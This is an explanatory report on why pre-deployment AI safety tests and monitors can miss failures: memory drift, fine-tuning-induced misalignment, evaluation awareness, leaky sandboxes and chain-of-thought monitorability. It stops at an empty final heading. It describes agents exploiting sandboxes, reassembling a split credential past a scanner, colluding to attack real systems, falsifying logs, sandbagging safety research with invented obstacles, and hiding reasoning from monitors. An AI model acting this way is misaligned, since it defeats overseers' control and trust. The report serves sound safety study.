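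The trend also appeared on OpenClaw and SecLaw, platforms that give an agent access to a user's files, command line and passwords. Al-Tawaha and colleagues filled the memory with up to 20,000 tokens of routine developer notes and checked whether the agent exposed planted credentials. Exposure rose with memory length in all seven combinations of model and platform. No agent flagged its own behaviour as unsafe.

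Shao and colleagues found a larger change in a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent worked through a set of programming problems three times and extracted strategies from its attempts. With those strategies in its context, its refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the attack success rate rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The baseline was the same agent without memory, so part of the drop in refusals may come from adding a long block of text rather than from what the strategies contained.

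Filters that inspect single requests and replies largely miss failures that originate in memory, according to *DriftGuard*. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) warns that memory can become "silently authoritative", because an agent may later treat a passing exchange as established knowledge. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that checks the retrieved records before the model answers. It caught 97.0% of violations in the medical office and 98.4% at the registrar, but its published scores imply that only about 54% and 40% of its alarms were correct.

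### Runs that last for hours or days

A model's context, the text it works from, grows with every step of a task. A long run can therefore reach states that no short test reached, even if it starts from the same state as a test.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. Limited use inside the company exposed failures that OpenAI's existing tests had missed. In one case, OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to Slack, but the public benchmark it was working on asked for submissions on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then posted publicly. In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using a credential, so the model split the credential into two pieces and reassembled them while its program ran.

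According to OpenAI, earlier models stopped at such barriers and returned to the user, but the new one kept trying, and a series of steps that each looked acceptable could lead to a result nobody would have approved. OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs. It paused access, trained the model to retain instructions, wrote new tests based on the incidents, and added a monitor that follows the whole run and can halt it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be of low severity.

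OpenAI gives no failure rates. The model's persistence was also new, so it is unclear how much the incidents were due to longer runs and how much to different training. The loss of instructions over long runs is clearer evidence of drift.

### New tools around the same model

Adding a tool changes a model's surroundings but not its weights. A model that has only answered questions may behave acceptably in every test, but those tests do not cover what it does with a command line.

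Some agents write their own tools or fetch them from public code collections. In tests by Shao and colleagues, agents built on leading models created and reused potentially vulnerable tools in over 76% of cases, and failed to identify and reject malicious external tools nearly 93% of the time.

The platform can also matter. In Al-Tawaha and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.4 exposed credentials in at most 10% of cases on OpenClaw but in up to 30% on SecLaw. The experiment had only 20 test tasks, so this difference is weak evidence at best.

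### Fine-tuning by customers

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on new examples, which some providers let customers supply. It changes the weights, so the hash no longer matches. A provider might still hope that training on a narrow task has only narrow effects.

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws, with no comments pointing them out. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on further tasks. It also gave misaligned answers to a selected set of unrelated questions 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model. Some of these answers claimed that AIs should enslave humans. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate of misaligned answers was about 50%. Researchers call this effect emergent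 misalignment.

Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user in the examples had asked for it, for instance to use in teaching. Betley and colleagues therefore suggest that the model picks up the apparent intent behind the answers as well as their content. A refusal test could miss the change, because the fine-tuned models typically still refused explicit harmful requests. Fine-tuning could also produce a model that misbehaved only when the prompt contained a trigger, such as a particular word.

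Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, measured the effect in eight open models, each fine-tuned on 13 datasets. For each of eight kinds of bad behaviour, they compared the rate before fine-tuning, *r*, with the rate after it, *r*′:

Δ = (*r*′ − *r*) / (1 − *r*).

If a behaviour rises from 20% to 60% of answers, Δ is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. The average Δ ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Control versions, fine-tuned on the same prompts with good answers, stayed close to zero.

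The two newest models changed least, but Betley and colleagues found the effect clearest in the most recent models. The result for Qwen3.8-27B may be weak evidence about the model's safety, because the fine-tuning method left much of its unusual architecture untouched. Ministral-3-14B lost 6.67 points on capability tests, so part of its high score may come from general damage. Each combination had only one training run.

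Domingues and colleagues also gave every fine-tuned model the eight questions that most earlier studies used. Models fine-tuned on insecure code scored 0 on these questions, although their score for discrimination rose by 0.18. Domingues and colleagues cite other work in which attempted fixes hid the misalignment, so that models passed standard tests and misbehaved only in certain contexts.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) raise the strongest doubts in *An Emergent Mirage*. They reproduced emergent misalignment but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the training data. Once they controlled for response length, earlier reports that a little further training reverses the misalignment largely failed to hold up. These findings weaken claims about a general law of misalignment, but they do not help a provider judge a customer's dataset in advance.

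Screening the training data is also an incomplete safeguard. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an experiment in which a misaligned model generated number sequences. The researchers removed every sequence containing a number with known bad associations, such as 666, but training another model on the remaining sequences could still make it misaligned.

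### Learning during use

In test-time training, a model adjusts some of its weights while it works on an input. In continual learning, it keeps adjusting them as it gains experience. The weights then change without a new release, and if each user has a separate copy, the provider no longer serves a single model.

Shao and colleagues measured the share of safe answers from two small Qwen models every ten steps during 200 steps of self-training, in which a model generates its own coding tasks and learns from solving them. The share clearly trended downward. Every self-trained model they compared with its starting point had become less safe, although nobody had trained any of them on harmful material.

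As of late 2026, no major developer appears to have released a general-purpose model that writes each user's conversations into its weights. Transformer quotes Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicting that "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. Google has built a prototype called Hope, whose parts update at different speeds. It outperformed a standard network on several benchmarks, but IBM's Goodhart said the results do not resolve forgetting. Developers may not need to solve the problem. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* describes their bet that a long enough context could hold months of experience without changing the weights.

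The clearest commercial case is Cursor, which makes an AI code editor. It trains Composer, its coding agent, on live interactions with users and produces a new checkpoint (a saved version of the weights) every five hours. Its Tab model, which suggests a programmer's next edit, handles over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor retrains it on which suggestions users accept. Releasing a Tab checkpoint and collecting data for the next step takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The company calls this approach unusual, since most providers release a named model every few months. According to a summary on daily.dev, a news site for programmers, models trained this way learned to make broken tool calls to avoid negative rewards and to postpone edits by asking unnecessary questions.

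Cursor trains shared models on many people's use, so its weights change over time but need not differ from one user to the next.

### Testing the changed system again

Developers can retest a system after it changes, as they already do for a new release. The work required depends on how often the system changes and how many versions exist at once.

Domingues and colleagues' benchmark has 3,202 test items and uses ten responses to each open-ended one, so a full test needs up to 32,020 responses, each graded by two AI judges. The table applies that figure to several rates of change.

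| How the system changes | Versions per year | Test responses per year |
|---|---|---|
| New release every three months | 4 | 128,000 |
| Every day | 365 | 11.7 million |
| Every five hours | 1,752 | 56 million |
| Every week, separately for a million users | 52 million | 1.7 trillion |

If generating and grading a response costs a tenth of a cent, a full test costs $32. Testing a model that changes every five hours would then cost about $56,000 a year, which a company could easily afford for a shared model. Testing every two hours would add about 384,000 responses a day to Tab's 400 million requests, or about one per thousand, though a test response is usually longer than a suggested edit.

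Testing a million separate versions every week would cost about $1.7 billion a year at the same price. A single round of testing uses more messages than a person sending an agent 20 a day would send in four years. Al-Tawaha and colleagues' protocol is much smaller, but its 80 test responses for every 200 interactions still add 40% to the number of responses. If an agent passed all 40 requests, its true failure rate on similar requests could still be about 7%. Testing a user's agent with its memory also means running the tests on that user's private records.

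Time can limit testing more than money does. A test of how a model behaves over a 24-hour run takes 24 hours, and by then a model that changes every five hours has changed four times. The developer could hold back each version until its tests finish, but the model would then learn from its users more slowly.

Developers can reduce the need for retesting by restricting what changes. In Al-Tawaha and colleagues' study, keeping only recent messages in memory held violations roughly level but made the assistant more forgetful. For repeated fine-tuning, *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes a method that leaves out the examples that would change the weights most. The method preserved alignment well in Qwen models but only modestly in Llama 3.1, and it added 51% to the computation.

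OpenAI concluded from its long-running model that "No fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior", and it now combines testing with monitoring and the ability to pause or roll back. Restoring an old checkpoint brings back a model that somebody has already tested. But for an agent with memory, rolling back deletes things its user wanted it to remember.

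## Behavioural tests and the conditions they assume

A developer who freezes a system and tests it thoroughly still has to infer from the tests how it will behave with real users. A behavioural test gives a model a task and records what it does. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, call it a central assumption of testing that this record is informative about ordinary use. The assumption has four parts:

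- The tested system is the deployed one.
- The test inputs resemble real inputs.
- The system does not act differently because it is in a test.
- The test environment is sealed, so that a run cannot affect other runs or the outside world.

Server faults, rounding, memory and fine-tuning can make the deployed system differ from the tested one. The other three premises can fail even if the two systems are identical.

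### What 10,000 passes establish

Suppose a model fails on a share *p* of tasks, and the tests are independent, so that the result of one does not affect the next. The chance of passing *n* tests in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after *n* passes, testers commonly set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *n* is large.

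If a system passes 10,000 tests in a row, we can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is at most about 0.03%. This means that if the rate were higher, 10,000 straight passes would happen less than 5% of the time. At a rate of 0.03%, a billion uses would still include about 300,000 failures.

A developer would need about three billion tests without a failure to bring the bound down to one failure in a billion uses. At a tenth of a cent each, they would cost $3 million, which a large company could afford. Writing three billion independent tests would be much harder. If 10,000 tests consist of 100 scenarios in 100 wordings each, and the wording hardly affects the results, the tester has closer to 100 tests and a bound of about 3%.

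The bound also applies only to the kinds of task the tester sampled. If one in 1,000 real uses is a kind of task the tests left out, a billion uses include a million such tasks, and a model that passed every test could fail them all.

A model that recognises tests weakens the bound in a different way. Let *a* be the share of tests that the model recognises and therefore passes, and let *d* be its failure rate in real use. It then fails tests at the rate (1 − *a*)*d*, so 10,000 passes show only that

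*d* ≤ 0.0003 / (1 − *a*).

If *a* is 90%, the limit on *d* rises to 0.3%, or 3 million failures in a billion uses. If *a* is 100%, the tests set no limit. This formula assumes that the model is equally likely to recognise any test, and *d* could exceed the limit if that is false. A model that recognised only 1% of the tests would pass all of them if those were the ones it would otherwise have failed, and it would then fail 10 million times in a billion uses.

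### Measuring whether a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. One way to measure it is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) uses this method and describes an earlier benchmark of 1,000 transcripts on which nine leading models scored up to 0.83, or 0.95 for transcripts of agents. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. The method assumes that the question does not itself make the model suspect a test and that the model answers honestly. It measures only whether a model can tell the difference when asked, which is weak evidence of whether the model considers the question unprompted or acts on the answer.

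Others count how often models mention a test in the reasoning text that many write before answering. Heidari and colleagues compared such statements with a measurement inside six open models. They took 16 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair beginning "You are talking to a real user:" and the other "You are talking to an AI evaluator:". They averaged the differences between the network's internal numbers for the two versions to get a direction along which they could place any new prompt as more or less test-like.

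In each model's best layer, this score separated benchmark prompts from real users' prompts at above 0.7 on the same scale. Benchmark questions also differ from ordinary chat in style, which may account for some of the separation. An AI judge read each model's replies to 1,000 benchmark prompts and found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of them. The two measures hardly agreed on individual prompts, and in four of the six models their strongest correlation was below what a random direction produced. A tester who reads only the replies could therefore get a very different answer from one who looks inside the network.

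### From 2% to 20.6% in one training run

OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, studied part of the training of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. During this period, OpenAI rewarded the model for solving hard tasks and had not yet begun safety training. Alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developer intends, were not part of the training. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that the share of these tests in which the model's reasoning mentioned an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%. On tests of engineering skill, the share remained at zero.

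Metagaming, a broader category that the researchers define as any reasoning about how someone will grade or oversee the task, increased on both kinds of test. Longer reasoning does not explain the increase, because in one test metagaming rose while the amount of reasoning stayed roughly constant.

OpenAI then compared the model from late in this stretch with the o3 it released, which had also had safety training. The results differed by test:

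| Test | Metagaming | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying a log to avoid a penalty | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
| Claiming to have finished an impossible coding task | 62.1% → 58.3% | not given |
| Underperforming on purpose in a quiz | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |

The log test looks like a success, but OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well or had learned not to write down its metagaming. The graders could also miss metagaming because the vocabulary changed during training. Words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" increasingly meant graders and overseers, and the researchers found these uses only through extensive manual reading.

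### What developers reported in 2026

A system card is a developer's description of a model's tests and risks. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote in the card for Claude Mythos 5 that evaluation awareness was significant and that the model did not always put it into words. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 put such awareness into words much more than earlier models did. OpenAI lists evaluation awareness among the limits on its alignment tests of GPT-6 Astra. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's statement that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of it.

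*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that 43% of the transcripts from automated audits of Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more out of 10. The figures for Opus 5.5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 were 36%, 35% and 32%. An AI judge assigns the scores after an investigator examines the network's internal signals. A 6 means that signs of test awareness appear to have shaped a concrete choice, which is a stronger claim than that the model noticed the test.

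The percentage does not show whether the choice was better or worse than the one the model would have made otherwise. cheema complains that the card offers little or no estimate of this, so a reader cannot tell how far or in which direction to adjust the audit results.

### Which way the bias runs

A model may behave better in tests than outside them, and some experiments support this. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes audits in which researchers suppressed one internal signal of test awareness. Misaligned behaviour rose moderately, to a rate above that of two earlier models but below that of Sonnet 4.5. Random changes to the network had much smaller effects, so general damage probably does not explain the increase. *Evaluation Awareness*, in its notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports a similar experiment that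 made the model cooperate more with misuse but had limited effects on deception.

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added a single line to a task that tempts a model to cheat, saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The cheating rate of Claude Fable 5.2 fell from 34% to 7%, while that of Fable 5.1 only fell from 57% to 53%. This is one artificial task and a couple of days' work, as peralice stresses.

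*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found the opposite bias at OpenAI. It compared how six models behaved in a test of whether agents respect warnings and in similar situations from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models' reasoning mentioned a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs and 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases.

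The model's success depended on what it thought the test was about. It succeeded 61.3% of the time when its reasoning identified the purpose correctly, but only 22.8% of the time when it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions planted in its input, presumably because it treated the warning as one of those instructions. Hsu and Arnesen also changed the prompts directly. Telling the model only that it was in a test had no significant effect, but naming the right purpose substantially raised its success rate, and naming the wrong one substantially lowered it. peralice's line also named what the benchmark measured, so the two results are compatible.

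The study matched tests to real cases only approximately, and six models from one company are a small sample. Even so, it shows that a developer cannot correct a test result simply by treating it as the best case and adding a safety margin, because for some tests the result is closer to the worst case.

These experiments compare prompts that mention a test with prompts that do not. A model may suspect a test in both cases, and the difference between them then understates the effect of awareness. Comparing tests with real use avoids this problem, but only for situations that have already occurred often enough to measure. An AI judge adds its own uncertainty. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* points out that Anthropic's judges come largely from the same model family as the model they assess, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

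### Inputs that stop looking real

Infobae reports OpenAI's finding that a test environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models can look artificial to the next. Stronger models more easily spot invented data, inconsistent replies from simulated tools, and obstacles that seem placed to provoke a reaction, so a test suite can lose its value even if nobody changes it.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed tests, monitoring of training and use, and adversarial audits. In the audits, AI agents with a lot of computing power searched for failures and found models that used other people's credentials to finish a task and models that fabricated records. Because these audits do not sample ordinary use, they can establish that a failure is possible but cannot provide a failure rate for the formula.

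Other evaluators have also moved away from artificial scenarios. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, gave little weight in its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) to benchmarks of how models tend to behave or to synthetic demonstrations of misalignment. It found that agents on hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to finish or appear to finish.

### Test environments that were not sealed

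Several incidents in 2026 showed that evaluators had been wrong about their own test environments. In July, about 1,200 OpenAI agents in separate sandboxes used an unsanctioned message board to work together, and they attacked the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, investigated and found that the agents had also spent days trying to trick the scoring system into accepting cheats (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

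Agents that exchange messages are not independent, so calculations that assume independent tests do not apply to them. If one agent discovers a cheat and shares it, a thousand passed tests may be evidence about a single discovery. A passed test also means little if the agent has deceived the scorer.

SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* describes a separate case in which an outside firm's test environment could reach the internet, although the instructions told the model it could not. The model attacked a real site as if it were part of the exercise. Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its own cybersecurity test runs and found three in which models had reached real systems. If such cases were spread evenly, a sample of 10,000 runs would have contained none about four times out of five.

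After these disclosures, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". The incidents also suggest that evaluation awareness can affect real systems as well as test results, because a model that wrongly concludes that a real system is part of a test may do things there that it would otherwise avoid.

### What the tests do not record

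Decades of processor testing did not expose the leak behind Spectre. The tests checked a chip's results and not its timing, so no number of further tests of the same kind would have exposed it.

AI tests usually record a final answer or the state of a task, such as whether a program works. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by thezvi, quotes an OpenAI report on a problem that does not show up in such records. OpenAI's researchers noticed that when Astra worked on safety research, it abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that did not exist. Each case looked like an ordinary poor attempt. In most cases, the reasoning text contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag it.

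The researchers gave Astra matched coding tasks that differed only in their stated purpose. It completed about 16% of the hidden requirements when the task was about improving capabilities and about 10% when it was about safety. One of the researchers, Marcus Williams, said they had no evidence that the underperformance was strategic. He suggested that the model may find the safety tasks suspicious but not want to refuse them outright.

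This method resembles the paired runs that expose a side channel, but it varies the stated purpose instead of the secret. The same design can test the effect of oversight. *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* (Fadelli) describes a study that gave ten models the same dilemmas and rules, with a cue that someone might or might not be monitoring the answers. Compliance differed by 5 to 50 percentage points, depending on the model. These were mostly older open models, and the cues were explicit, so the results are weak evidence of how current systems respond to subtler cues.

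Paired tests reveal only differences that somebody thought to look for. Researchers happened to be using Astra for safety research, which is how they noticed that its work there was weaker. A team that used it only to build products might never have varied the stated purpose of a task.

### Testing the whole system at once

Tests arguably need fewer assumptions than proofs. A proof about software comes with a list of assumptions about the layers below, like the one seL4's developers published. A test on the deployed system needs no such list because the compiler, the number format and the chip all affect the result, including through faults nobody knows about. Spectre supports this argument, since its discoverers demonstrated the leak by running programs on real processors, while the proofs of the time described processors without caches.

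The argument is right about the layers below, because a developer who tests on the servers that customers use doesn't have to assume that some other machine behaves the same way, at least for the servers and hours that the tests cover. But a test covers only the inputs somebody tried, whereas a proof about seL4 covers every possible request to the kernel. Testing the whole system also doesn't make inputs realistic, stop a model from recognising a test, or seal the environment. And a fault can be present in a test without showing in its score, as Anthropic found in 2025 when Claude's benchmark results hardly changed while its servers were producing wrong tokens.

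Developers can study real use to reduce their reliance on realistic test inputs. OpenAI replays anonymised conversations with simulated tools, though Infobae notes that a model may detect inconsistencies in the simulated replies. OpenAI also monitors all external use of Astra that involves tools. Monitoring doesn't assume that tests resemble real use, but it finds a failure only after it has reached a user, and only if the monitor recognises it.

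## Reading a model's reasoning and internal states

OpenAI's monitors for Astra read both its actions and its chain of thought, the text that a reasoning model writes before it answers or acts. A destructive act is usually visible from actions alone, but the reason for poor work seldom is. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a monitor that sees only actions has trouble telling whether a model underperformed on purpose or lacked the ability.

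A developer can also examine a model's activations, the numbers the network computes while processing an input. Interpretability is the study of what these numbers mean. Reading a model's reasoning and examining its activations both depend on assumptions about how the model is built.

### Why models write their reasoning down

A transformer, the design behind most large language models, passes its input through a fixed stack of layers and outputs one token. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, explains that even the leading models cannot solve a complex problem in one pass. They write down an intermediate result, read it back as input and continue.

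A network with 50 layers can carry out at most 50 steps in sequence without passing through text. If the model writes 200 tokens, the chain can reach 10,000 steps, but it passes through the written text 200 times. The text is therefore part of the computation on hard problems, which need more sequential steps than the network has layers. Monitoring relies on the assumptions that harmful plans are hard in this sense, so a model cannot work them out without writing, and that what it writes reflects what determines its answer.

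In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) called monitoring a model's chain of thought a new and fragile opportunity for safety. They accepted that some misbehaviour would go unnoticed, recommended monitoring alongside other methods, and asked developers to consider how their design decisions would affect monitorability. The paper's 41 authors include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

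Training can undermine monitoring. If a developer penalises a model whenever a grader finds a bad plan in its reasoning text, the model can avoid the penalty either by no longer making such plans or by no longer writing them down, and the grader cannot tell which has happened. After enough training of this kind, harmless text is poor evidence of harmless intentions. A change of architecture can also undermine monitoring if it lets the model carry out longer reasoning without writing it as text.

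### Layers that run more than once

In a looped transformer, a block of layers runs several times on its own output before the model writes a token. Raschka, who writes about model architectures, gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs the same 22 layers twice. It runs as many layers per token as a 44-layer network but stores the weights of only 22. Researchers call the intermediate states, which are not written out as tokens, "neuralese".

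In early September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI had used this method, also known as recurrent depth, in part of Astra. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future…*, collected the reactions. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Pachocki replied that OpenAI cared deeply about monitoring, and other OpenAI researchers said the company had limited the looping to keep the reasoning legible. According to Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem*, Pachocki also said that the depth of OpenAI's current models was "within a factor of two of GPT-4".

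Astra, a looped model, still writes out its reasoning on harder problems, contrary to Kahn's claim that a looped model's only output in natural language is its final answer. Raschka thinks the alarm was overdone, because looping only reuses layers. The text of a model that runs 22 layers twice should be about as informative as the text of an ordinary 44-layer model.

This answers the worry about Astra better than the worry about its successors. The developer of an ordinary network has to fix its depth before training and use computation for every layer throughout. A looped network may allow more loops after training. Huginn, an open research model with 3.5 billion weights, was trained with about 32 loops and could use 64 afterwards. If this works for the largest models, a developer under competitive pressure could lengthen the unwritten part of the reasoning without training a new model.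 Other looped models have so far used far fewer loops, with four in Ouro and two in Nanbeige, which suggests that many loops are not yet worth the computation. But these models are all small, and the result for large ones could differ. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting organisation AI Futures Project, told Pachocki that other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not, and urged him to lead work on an industry standard.

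### What OpenAI measured in Astra

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that leading models could seldom shape their reasoning text when asked to. Until recently, this result was reassuring, because it suggested that models were unlikely to be able to disguise that text.

That reassurance lasted six months, until OpenAI published its *Safety overview* (2026) with Astra on 3 September. The *Safety overview* reports that Astra controls its reasoning text better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers instructed Astra to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could conceal complex reasoning inside unrelated text, so the risk may be largely confined to tasks that the model can do without writing its reasoning down.

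Astra can do many more of those tasks than earlier models could. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggest that the length of task it can complete without written reasoning, measured in human working time, may have grown about tenfold. Understanding AI cites an independent test in which Astra's odds of solving a reasoning task without written reasoning were 8.6 times those of the next best model. For example, if that model solved 20% of the tasks, Astra would solve about 68%.

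OpenAI also tested Astra without asking it to hide anything. Astra performed a task, and a second model, the monitor, answered a question about what Astra had done, such as whether a hint in the prompt had influenced Astra's answer. The score is the share of real cases the monitor catches, multiplied by the share of other cases it correctly clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores 0.

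Monitors that read only the reasoning text scored lower on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol at most text lengths. Monitors that saw everything also mostly scored lower on Astra, while those that saw only actions scored higher. Most of the gap for the reasoning text arose because Astra's reasoning was shorter, was more often empty or nearly so, and left out evidence that the monitor needed. Most of this gap closed when Astra wrote more.

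In two test settings, the gap remained even when the texts were equally long. One setting used health questions with a patient's opinion added. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the justification in its reasoning text appeared independent of it. Yet Astra's final answers acknowledged the opinion more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did.

An empty chain of thought is easy to notice because the monitor has nothing to read, and an operator can count how often this happens. A plausible justification that omits the real influence can go unnoticed, because the monitor receives fluent, relevant text and clears the case. OpenAI could detect the omission only because it had added the opinion itself and could compare answers with and without it.

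OpenAI is fairly confident that its training did not directly grade the reasoning text to any significant degree. It is also quite confident that changes in architecture do not explain why Astra controls the text better. That ability grew during reinforcement learning, along with the ability to solve problems without text. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) reports more generally that models that predict text better before reinforcement learning also reason better without writing, and that some architectural changes improve this ability too. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase control over the text. OpenAI calls its measures of these abilities imperfect proxies but expects models to become harder to monitor as they grow more capable.

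These results partly support both sides of the September dispute. Pachocki had said that monitoring might get harder for reasons unrelated to architecture, and better prediction is one of them, but architecture matters too. The assumption behind monitoring also now looks harder to protect than it did in 2025, because a developer who is willing to leave the reasoning text ungraded is still unlikely to train a model that predicts text less well.

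OpenAI calls monitorability a core pillar of its safety cases. It has said it will not accept further decline beyond an unspecified limit unless it finds new ways to show that a model's good behaviour extends to new situations. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang, another author of the 2025 paper. In an open letter afterwards, they argued for a stricter rule under which companies would not go ahead with developments that further reduce monitorability while safety depends on it. They link their dismissal to such warnings, but OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information.

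### Training a model to write informative reasoning

The decline may be partly reversible. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards reasoning text for being informative about the model's own output. The measure is mutual information, the amount by which reading the text *C* reduces uncertainty about the output *Y*:

*I*(*C*; *Y*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *C*),

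where *H* is uncertainty in bits. If two answers are equally likely before someone reads the text and one is certain afterwards, the text carries one bit. The method uses no monitor during training, so the model does not learn to satisfy one.

Bakker and Anwar tried the method on three models whose reasoning had deliberately been made less monitorable through other training, for example by compressing it or by penalising what a monitor found. Monitoring improved in all three. In models without such training, the method made unsafe responses easier to predict from the reasoning text.

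These results show that training can also help. They are weaker evidence about Astra's silent failures, because a false justification can predict an answer perfectly. If a model recommends a drug because of a patient's opinion, but its text argues for the drug on medical grounds, a reader could predict the recommendation from the text without learning its cause.

### What interpretability takes for granted

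OpenAI is also investigating monitors that read activations. A common tool is the probe, a simple classifier that looks for a pattern in the activations. Heidari and colleagues did something similar when they placed prompts along a direction from more to less test-like. Another common tool is ablation, in which researchers switch off one part of a network and observe what changes.

A group of AI safety researchers argues that such work rests on two assumptions. The first, fixity of structure, is that as AI systems become more capable, their structural properties stay stable enough for the techniques that identify them to remain relevant. The second, reliability of extrapolation, is that researchers can use those properties to make dependable claims about safety. The group counts a network's architecture as part of its substrate, along with the number format and the chips.

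The assumptions could fail even if the network stays the same. In the group's hypothetical example, researchers build probes that detect planning inside a model. A company then makes the model part of an agent with stored notes and tools, and some of the planning moves into the notes. The probes still work as built, but they miss the plans in the notes. The group also imagines a more extreme case, in which AI systems redesign themselves faster than people can study them, but its evidence from existing systems is more modest.

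### Attention tools for a network without attention

In a transformer, a mechanism called attention calculates how much each earlier token contributes to the current one. Researchers can read these numbers directly as a table, and many tools do this. Mamba, a different architecture, has no such table and instead keeps a running state that it updates at each token.

In 2024 Ali and colleagues showed that the table is still there implicitly. In simplified form, Mamba computes a state *h* and an output *y* from inputs *x*:

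*h*ₜ = *a*ₜ*h*ₜ₋₁ + *b*ₜ*x*ₜ and *y*ₜ = *c*ₜ*h*ₜ.

Substituting each state into the next gives *y*ₜ as a weighted sum of all the inputs so far, where input *x*ₛ has weight *c*ₜ(*a*ₜ*a*ₜ₋₁…*a*ₛ₊₁)*b*ₛ. If every *a* is 0.5 and every *b* and *c* is 1, the current token has weight 1, the one before it 0.5, and the one before that 0.25. These weights can serve as an attention table, but the researchers had to alter the transformer tools before using them.

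This is evidence against the assumption that structure is fixed, but it weakens the argument for interpretability only to a limited extent. The failure was obvious, since a tool that reads an attention table cannot run on a network without one. Nobody drew a false conclusion about Mamba from it, and one research team could repair it. The group describes the architectural shifts so far as minor.

### A network that hides the loss of a part

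Layer normalisation rescales a network's internal numbers to a standard size. Descriptions of a network often leave it out or treat it as passive. It also affects ablation experiments, in which researchers remove a component, because networks often compensate for the removal (self-repair).

Suppose the numbers entering the normalisation step add up to 6 in the direction of the right answer and 8 in an unrelated direction. Their overall size is √(6² + 8²) = 10, so after division the answer's signal is 0.6. If researchers remove a component that contributed 2 to the answer, 4 remains. The signal would fall to 0.4 if the divisor stayed at 10. But the overall size falls to √(4² + 8²) ≈ 8.9, so the signal falls only to about 0.45, and the rescaling hides about a quarter of the component's effect.

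Rushing and Nanda measured this in real networks in 2024. When they removed an attention head from a Pythia model with 160 million weights, the rescaling accounted for about 30% of self-repair on average. They measured this on the 2% of tokens where the head had the largest direct effect, and described the figure as directional rather than precise.

The architecture had not changed here, so the result bears on how reliable extrapolation is. A researcher who removes a component and sees little change may wrongly conclude that it matters little, and nothing in the output reveals the error. Researchers who know about the rescaling can correct for it by keeping the old divisor, but they cannot correct for mechanisms they have not found.

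### What would settle the dispute

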